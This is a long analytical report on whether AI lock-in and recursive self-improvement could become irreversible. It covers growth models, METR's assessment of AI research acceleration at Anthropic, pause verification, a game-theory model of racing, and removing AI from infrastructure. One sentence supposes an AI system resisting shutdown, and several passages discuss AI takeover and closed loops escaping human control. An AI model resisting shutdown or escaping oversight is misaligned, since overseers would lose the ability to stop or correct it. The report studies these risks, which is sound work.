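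If nobody has bought control of the future because the agents they would rely on die, steal or lose interest, that is a poor reason to think nobody will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to provide an agent that does none of these things.

Hanson's 2022 response to MacAskill, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that an immortal agent would not necessarily have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Hanson also argues that immortality does not lead to conquest. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a power that both keeps its values stable and takes over the world. Hanson thinks only a very fast takeoff by a single AI comes close to producing such a power, and he doubts this will happen.

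The comparison with firms and nations is a good objection to relying on immortality alone. But the safeguard proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* is to reload an exact copy of an institution's founder and ask for a ruling, which no firm has ever been able to do. The paper's argument also doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, since the major powers could set up a dominant institution by agreement. Hanson adds that even a dominant power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but *AGI and Lock-in* counts anything that lasts millions of years as lock-in.

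Competition might instead narrow the future. Hanson himself expects it to favour some values over others in the long run. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than foragers but won the fights over land because farming fed more people per acre.

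Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, there is at least a 12.5% chance that humanity never chooses its future. He also suggests that competition now looks weaker than it is because technology changes too fast for any set of practices to drive out the rest. If invention slowed, the most competitive practices might take over and stay dominant indefinitely. MacAskill expects the end of invention to help rulers keep control, but on Assadi's account it could leave everyone, including rulers, with less choice.

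### Decay in large systems

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large systems lose the ability to adapt. When programmers add features to old software, they link parts that used to be separate. Each later change then takes more work, until somebody discards the program and writes a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way, and Hanson suspects that empires do too. A world government might also lose the ability to adapt, with no healthier rival to replace it.

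He later added a study of ancient states as evidence. It covered the lifespans of 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Scheffer and colleagues report in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. Firms don't fit a simple picture of decay either. Hanson notes that older firms grow more slowly, but that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age.

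Even if the risk levelled off at one in a thousand a year, it would still be far too high for lock-in, so the sceptics' case does not depend on the risk continuing to rise. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a regime to become much safer as it ages, and the average premodern state evidently did not. The reply is that those states had mortal rulers and armed neighbours, so the study can't show how the risk would change with age in a state that had neither.

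Hanson is not sure that a world government would decay. The same essay warns of a global totalitarian regime "well-entrenched against resistance". In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about his own invention, futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible might be good at stopping rivals from arising. He also thinks MacAskill's proposed remedy for lock-in, a long period of reflection before any irreversible step, is dangerous, because any authority strong enough to protect that period could freeze values itself. His doubts about lock-in are therefore strongest for a world that stays decentralised.

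### The wash-out objection

The "wash-out" objection is that other events will eventually swamp the effects of what people do now. Many who make this objection treat extinction as the only exception.

MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that past upheaval does not imply future upheaval. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that a chaotic process can settle. Friction slows a roulette wheel, and for history to settle, something must play the same role. He suggests technologies that would protect rulers from death, rebellion and surprise, so his case depends on whether those technologies work.

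He also argues against people who accept the objection but still want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future. AIs that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling that outcome worse requires judging that some civilisations will be better than others in the very long run, and people who think such judgements are hopeless can't make an exception for this one.

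Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and makes no exception for extinction. He argues that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. One of his reasons is that any action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite benefit. Another is that people have no idea which actions make good outcomes more likely that far ahead. He does not think anyone can be confident even that human extinction would do more harm than good.

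This challenges MacAskill's requirement that an effect change the value of the future in a predictable direction, but not lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. If a coin toss decided which of two constitutions would govern for the next billion years, the toss would lock in the winner even if nobody could tell which was better.

### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history. Part of his case was that advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. Hanson criticised that part, and Karnofsky conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

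Like MacAskill, Karnofsky still thinks technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, but he is much less sure that it could end competition between them. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad, and better technology would help the attacker too. Competition might end if one country gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

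Karnofsky and Hanson had already argued about this in the comments on Hanson's blog. Karnofsky had imagined a virtual world of digital people that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. Hanson replied that this was beside the point, because only a civilisation-wide government or a large advantage for defenders could protect such a world from outsiders, and either could also protect a society of ordinary people. Karnofsky answered that locking in some things may bring little competitive disadvantage. Modern states have differed widely in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economic and military rivals, so a regime might make its ideology permanent without falling behind.

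Hanson seems right that resetting does nothing to stop an invasion. Karnofsky's answer reduces the protection a regime would need, but the regime's ideology could not slow its economic growth by more than a tiny amount. If two economies started out the same size and one grew by 2% a year and the other by 2.1%, the slower one would be less than half the size of the other after a thousand years.

Karnofsky thinks most of his argument holds even without lock-in, because this century could still be people's last chance to shape the transition to a world they no longer run. He also points out that the future might stay open only because somebody took measures to prevent both lock-in and unrestrained competition.

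### How past predictions of irreversible change have fared

People have often declared a change permanent. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787, before he became president, that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Adams thought that if they started out wrong, only an accident would put them right. The table compares his prediction with four other well-known ones.

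| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Adams, 1787: American institutions will last for thousands of years, and so will their faults | Americans replaced their national constitution two years later and abolished slavery in 1865, but Massachusetts still uses the constitution that Adams drafted |
| Edward Jenner, 1801: vaccination will wipe out smallpox | The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and it has not returned |
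| Senator Morris Sheppard, 1930: repeal of Prohibition is as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument | The states ratified its repeal in 1933 |
| The Franck Report, 1945: without an international agreement, using the atomic bomb will start an arms race that secrecy cannot prevent | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and nine states now have them |
| Erich Honecker, January 1989: the Berlin Wall will stand for another 50 or 100 years if the reasons for it remain | It fell ten months later |

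In this small, hand-picked set, the predictions about a discovery or an eradication were more accurate than those about institutions. An institution needs people to keep supporting it, while nobody has to do anything for a disease to stay extinct. MacAskill's examples of persecution fit this pattern. The Catharist sect had vanished from Europe by 1350, more than a century after Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against it, and the medieval movement never recovered. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, but within a few years her successor had outlawed the Mass.

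The invention of the atomic bomb can't be undone, because no government can make the world forget how to build one, but it left much about the future open. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and there are still far fewer. If the comparison holds, once people learn how to build self-improving AI they will never unlearn it, but what they do with it could still vary widely.

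The failed institutions are weaker evidence against lock-in, because most had rivals. In a 2005 blog post for Econlib, Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian states have to control who succeeds their leaders if they are to last. But while freer countries exist, they must either expose potential successors to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind. Honecker's East Germany, for example, could not keep out West German television. A totalitarian world government would have no outside world to worry about, which is why Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger.

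### Recursive self-improvement without a threshold

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is that improves. It might be a single model, a model and the tests that grade it, or a whole company. He argues that in practice, self-improvement means replacing a particular human judgement with an automatic signal, such as whether a piece of code runs. This works well where a computer can check the answer. Elsewhere, a system that learns only from its own output may become like a microphone too close to its speaker, amplifying the same sound until it turns into noise. Salvaggio thinks the system needs varied input and something that can redirect it to avoid this.

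He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. Better agents could overturn that finding. His question about the "self" would remain, but the outside signal he asks for need not come from a person, since an AI that ran its own laboratory would get signals from its experiments. Whether the loop needs people matters for irreversibility because people can stop a loop that depends on their judgement by withholding it.

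Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that automating tasks is several steps away from recursive self-improvement. He cites programming as a precedent. Many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point and still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same course, with people doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely.

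In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) expects much faster progress but sees no clear point at which self-improvement begins. According to the post, a crude form is already under way, as AI agents help build the exercises on which companies train the next models, and it will grow in scale and sophistication. Similarly, engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

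A process can grow out of earlier tools and still cross a threshold, however. Suppose each improvement to AI makes possible further improvements worth *k* times as much. The total gain is then 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) times the first improvement. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99, but when *k* reaches 1 the total has no limit. Fermi's pile crossed that line with its 57th layer of uranium. (Whether limited hardware and harder problems would keep *k* below 1 is a separate question.)

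A gradual process can also pass a point of no return without anyone noticing. Hunters killed passenger pigeons for decades, and no single hunt looked decisive. At some point too few birds remained for the species to recover, probably years before the last one died in 1914. Narayanan accepts that something similar could happen with AI. He thinks people can stay in control while they have enough points of contact with the process. But he thinks "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors, could end that control.

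### Doubts that faster progress would not answer

Some of these objections would weaken if AI kept improving quickly. Agents might learn to abandon bad ideas, and might take over the loosely defined work that Narayanan expects people to keep.

The objection from competition applies even if AI becomes much more capable. If every major power has better AI, each also faces stronger rivals. Rapid progress would end the competition only if one power got far ahead, or if the powers used their AI to enforce an agreement.

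However capable AI becomes in the next decade, there will still be no track record of an institution surviving for a million years. Schwitzgebel's doubt about predicting what is good over a billion years would also remain, and may grow if the world becomes stranger.

A narrower doubt about a distinct threshold remains. An AI could be better than people at every part of AI research while its developers still required human approval before it trained a successor. Dropping that requirement, and so closing the loop, would be a separate decision, which Narayanan considers a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used. But if the developers could no longer stop an AI from training a successor without their approval, its capability alone could close the loop.

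## Can self-improvement be stopped or wound back once it has begun?

People might be able to stop self-improvement, so that AI gets no better, even after AI has taken over the research. Returning to the AI of some earlier date is much harder. How much time people would have to do either depends on how fast self-improvement runs, and economists have a simple model of that.

### When growth speeds up by itself

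Call the level of AI software *S*, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with it. Its growth rate depends on how much research effort goes in and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

growth rate of *S* = (research effort)^λ ÷ *S*^β

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve halves each time the software doubles. They note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

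When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Effort then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate varies as *S*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if *r* = λ ÷ β is more than 1. If *r* is less than 1, growth slows even though AI is still improving itself.

The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

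| *r* | Time each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% more than the last | 15 years |
| 1 | The same as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less than the last | 2.9 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the model must fail before then, as chips, data or ideas run short.

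The process can be stopped even if *r* is above 1, because *r* only describes growth while somebody supplies the chips and the electricity. With no chips running, research effort and growth are both zero, whatever *r* is. Even a partial shutdown would slow growth substantially. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and a government switches off nine-tenths of the chips. Growth falls to about a sixteenth of its old rate. It still accelerates, but it regains its old speed only after the software has improved a millionfold. If the software had been doubling every six months before the shutdown, that would take about 57 years.

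The shutdown would not lower *S*, however. Each remaining chip would run software as good as it was the day before.

### Bottlenecks, spurts and brakes

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else runs short. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drop both assumptions. In their model, AI can keep progress accelerating without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs if the product of three numbers is more than 1: *r*, the extent to which more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extent to which better algorithms make AI more capable. The intelligence explosion that Good predicted might not follow, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI improves.

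Cunningham and colleagues base a rough calibration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks. In it, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. Because 9% is 0.6 of 15%, each improvement would lead to further improvements worth about 0.6 times as much, and the total gain would eventually reach about 2.5 times the original one. The process would then gradually stop if outside inputs stopped growing. But the 9% is very uncertain and seems to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

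Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that stage a thousandfold, the total falls by only about half. AI might also improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at other work. An acceleration confined to such tasks would probably be easier to stop, since fewer people outside the AI companies would depend on it.

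*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the same feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number equals χ × *a* ÷ σ, where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could add to the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how fast research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

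In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before AGI. AGI arrives after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback, and the AI keeps its gains when the amplification ends, though the whole episode might look like ordinary progress. In the most extreme scenario, feedback cuts the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose the inputs to show the effects of different strengths of feedback and does not offer them as forecasts.

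Under the formula, the process could also be slowed without switching everything off. If the reproduction number were 1.5, a rule that halved how much of AI's research went into the next model would lower it to 0.75. A compulsory delay would leave the number above 1 but limit the speed of amplification, because however much research AI does, an improvement has to reach a successor before it can speed up research again. If a new generation takes six months and regulators add six months of testing, the highest possible rate of amplification halves.

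Companies can also amplify one another's gains when none of them could sustain the process alone. For example, three companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and 0.3 from the work of each of the others, for a total of 1.2. If one company stops work and stops sharing results, the total for each of the other two falls to 0.9, which is below 1, so the amplification ends for everyone.

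The pace of building computing capacity is a separate limit on self-improvement. Burtsev supposes, again for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that capacity grows by about 28% a year. If the first AGI used all existing capacity, building enough for superintelligence would take about 18 years, however good the research was.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

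METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how far the feedback has gone at any company. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

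METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

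Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex real-world work.

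METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Under their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, an effect this large by November had a chance of under 4%.

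Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

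The most important finding here is that AI research can speed up a great deal without faster growth in training compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers this evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The finding does not test a more moderate view that he finds plausible, on which a shortage of compute limits AI research to several times today's pace. He thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

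In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast even with a reproduction number below 1, which is another reason for caution. METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed is therefore not enough to show whether the process would keep accelerating by itself, and it is even weaker evidence about whether people could stop it.

### The view from inside and Cotra's reading

Anthropic had published its own account, *When AI builds itself*, five months earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat high. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight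 times as much code implies that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive.

Other results in the essay concern which parts of research AI can do. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. The average speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, people chose an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and Claude agents designed all the experiments. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

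Choosing what to do next was harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

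As long as people still set the direction of self-improvement, they can stop it by no longer doing so. Their own speed also limits its pace. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and relates this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast. A company that wants to go faster has an incentive to remove this bottleneck, and Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. If AI one day does all the research, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on computing power and how efficiently AI uses it, so the main way left to slow the process would be to control the chips.

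Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Growth in training compute has not accelerated, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that the increase is now perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

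Her main conclusion is that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But if labour and experimental compute matter equally, as her estimate assumes, whoever controls the chips would also have a great deal of power, because cutting compute to a tenth would cancel out a tenfold gain in labour.

Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They call for an urgent pause. Like Cotra's extrapolation, their forecast describes what will happen if people let the process run.

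### What a halt would undo

People could halt AI development in several ways. The table sets out what each would leave behind and how somebody could reverse it. (A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned.)

| What people do | What they leave behind | What it takes to reverse the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Saved copies of the half-trained model, and all other research | Restarting the chips |
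| Withdraw a model from its users | The model itself, which its developer may still be able to use | A decision to allow it again |
| Delete a model's weights | The code, the data and the people who trained it | Training the model again |
| Stop using a published method | Copies of the paper, and everyone who has read it | One group's decision to use the method |

Stopping large training runs would leave most AI research untouched. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A halt meant to stop self-improvement would have to cover the experiments too.

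On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This shows that a state can still act against a leading AI company. But both models were available again on July 1, after 19 days. METR found that Anthropic worked at about twice its old pace during a year that includes those 19 days, so the interruption cannot have set the company back very far.

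A halt to AI development would be easy to reverse, because it lasts only while the people who imposed it, and all their successors, choose to keep it. If a halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of ending within seven years.

Deleting the weights would be more drastic, since nobody could restore the model just by signing an order. It would work only if no other copy existed. Lifland and colleagues think China might be able to steal the weights of an AI that could replace human researchers, and could probably steal the recipe for training it. Anyone with the recipe could make a similar model, and doing so would get cheaper over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. They cite one estimate that algorithms have recently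 been cutting the computing power needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $4 million to recreate five years after it was deleted, even if chips got no cheaper. A pause that stopped large training runs but allowed research on algorithms would therefore become easier to break every year.

A published method is the hardest of these to remove, because people would have to forget it. Secret methods are easier to lose. By the 2000s the United States had lost much of the knowledge it needed to make Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads, because few people had ever known the process and the government had closed the plant. Engineers did make the material again, after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a long pause might erase some of them.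 But people would still know that the methods exist and work, which is a large part of what a rival needs to recreate them.

An AI system that resisted being switched off would make any of these steps harder. Without such resistance, people could stop self-improvement for as long as they controlled the chips, but they could only partly wind it back.

### What a verified pause needs

Anthropic said on June 4, 2026, eight days before the Commerce Department's order, that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, according to Scientific American. The company expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

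Anthropic says a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The agreement would need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites arms control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as precedents, but it points out that such regimes took decades to build and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. That treaty came into force in 1988 and lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it, which shows that being able to detect cheating doesn't keep governments in an agreement.

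METR's work at Anthropic suggests that inspectors would need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models Anthropic was using internally. Inspectors who tested only public products might miss a secret project. Those with METR's level of access would do much better, but METR was there by invitation and let the company decide what to publish. Rival governments would have to accept inspectors they had not chosen, who might learn enough to help a competitor.

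Agreeing on a trigger could be just as difficult. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now met the condition for dramatic acceleration. The company told prospective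 investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition.

If a treaty had used the same threshold, its members could have disagreed in good faith about whether the pause should have begun. A threshold based on something easier to count, such as the number of chips in a data centre, would cause fewer disputes but be a poorer guide to how much research AI is doing.

A company could also pause alone, and immediately. Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front. That is probably right if the others are close behind and can keep going without the paused company's results. In the example of the three companies that amplify one another's gains, one company's pause would end the amplification, although the other two would still make progress. The effect of a lone pause therefore depends on how much the companies learn from each other, which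 nobody seems to have measured.

Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR estimates that his company was still moving at about twice its old pace in October. This is consistent with the position that Anthropic would pause only if its rivals did.

### A game between two developers

Conitzer analyses this situation as a game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also does some expected damage, which both players suffer equally. The table shows the payoff to one player, "you", for different amounts of damage.

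| Damage from starting | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, and two starts do twice as much | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Start |
| 3/4, and two starts do twice as much | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Start |
| 3/2, and two starts do twice as much | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Hold off |
| 3/2, however many start | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do what the other does |

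With damage of 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start they each end up with −1/2, when they could have had 0. Some people at the FAR.AI event described the race to self-improvement this way, and others disagreed. With Conitzer's numbers, the description fits only when the danger is moderate. If the damage is 1/4, both players are better off when both start. If it is 3/2 and each start adds to it, starting hurts even the player who does it, so a sensible player would hold off without a treaty.

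The last row assumes that the players share a single risk, meaning that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger, so if one player has already started, the other may as well start too and get the benefit. If one holds off, the other should too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

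Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that a single candle could burn it down. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. He finds it odd that two people would end up in this position, and his best explanation is habit. They used to have tiny, safe candles, and each still expects the other to light candles now that the shops sell only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect one another to continue development because it used to be less dangerous. He thinks people in either situation should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

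The two versions of the game call for different kinds of pause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust is not enough, because each player gains 1/4 by starting even if the other is certain to hold off. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed 1/4. If inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the penalty itself must exceed 1/2. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rival states could serve as that penalty.

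In the Stag Hunt, the players mainly need reassurance that the other will hold off. Holding off is the better choice if the chance that the other player will start is below one in three when the damage is 3/2, or below nine in ten when the damage is 10. The more dangerous both players believe self-improvement to be, the less they need to trust each other, so shared evidence of the danger might help sustain a pause as much as inspections would.

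The game also makes starting irreversible. Suppose that two starts do twice the damage of one, and that a newly invented, reliable way to stop the process midway cuts the expected damage of each start from 3/2 to 3/4. Before the invention, neither player had a reason to start, and both got 0. Afterwards, each has a reason to start whatever the other does, and both end up with −1/2.

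## Can AI be taken out of critical infrastructure?

Halting AI development would not remove the AI that banks, hospitals and governments already use. No country has tried to remove it across a whole sector. The nearest case is the Pentagon's removal of one company's models in 2026. The other evidence comes from phone networks, voting machines, power stations and old software. These technologies did not make the kinds of decisions that people now hand to AI, so they are better evidence about how hard it is to replace a tool than about whether people can resume making those decisions themselves.

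### Advice and control

AI is already common in infrastructure, mostly to inform people's decisions. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 75% of British financial firms were using AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. According to US government figures published in 2025, 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Such a system might warn that a patient is likely to get worse, and a doctor or nurse then decides what to do. The Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, about half of the professionals used AI tools every day. Agents that carry out long tasks alone have spread since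 most of these figures were collected, so the share of uses with no person involved has probably grown.

An organisation that removes an AI adviser still has the people who acted on its advice, though they are less well informed, but if the AI was in control, somebody has to take over its work. Google moved from AI advice to AI control of its data centre cooling in two years. In 2016 an AI from its DeepMind laboratory recommended settings, and staff decided whether to use them. By 2018 the AI was changing the settings itself, although operators could return to conventional control at any time. Card payments have moved further towards automatic control, since software can decline a suspicious purchase before any person has seen it.

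Operators of power grids and phone networks have been more cautious. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advised that language models should not make safety decisions in industrial control systems. According to Telecompaper's *BT plans live trial of AI-RAN on EE network in 2027*, the phone company BT will test how AI can help a live mobile network in Birmingham respond to changing demand.

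Even an AI that only gives advice can become hard to remove if people build on what it makes possible. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, partly by working out how much current each line can safely carry at a given moment. Suppose a grid operator used some of that capacity to connect new factories and then had to give up the AI. It would have to build more lines or supply less power, even if its engineers still knew how to run the grid without AI.

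### The Pentagon replaces Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, according to Air Force Times (2026). Staff used it to analyse intelligence, help plan operations and write software. But Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026).

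The people who had to remove Claude from Pentagon systems expected the work to be slow. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on many workflows that programmers had built with Claude. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed in the hope that the two sides would settle, and others went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

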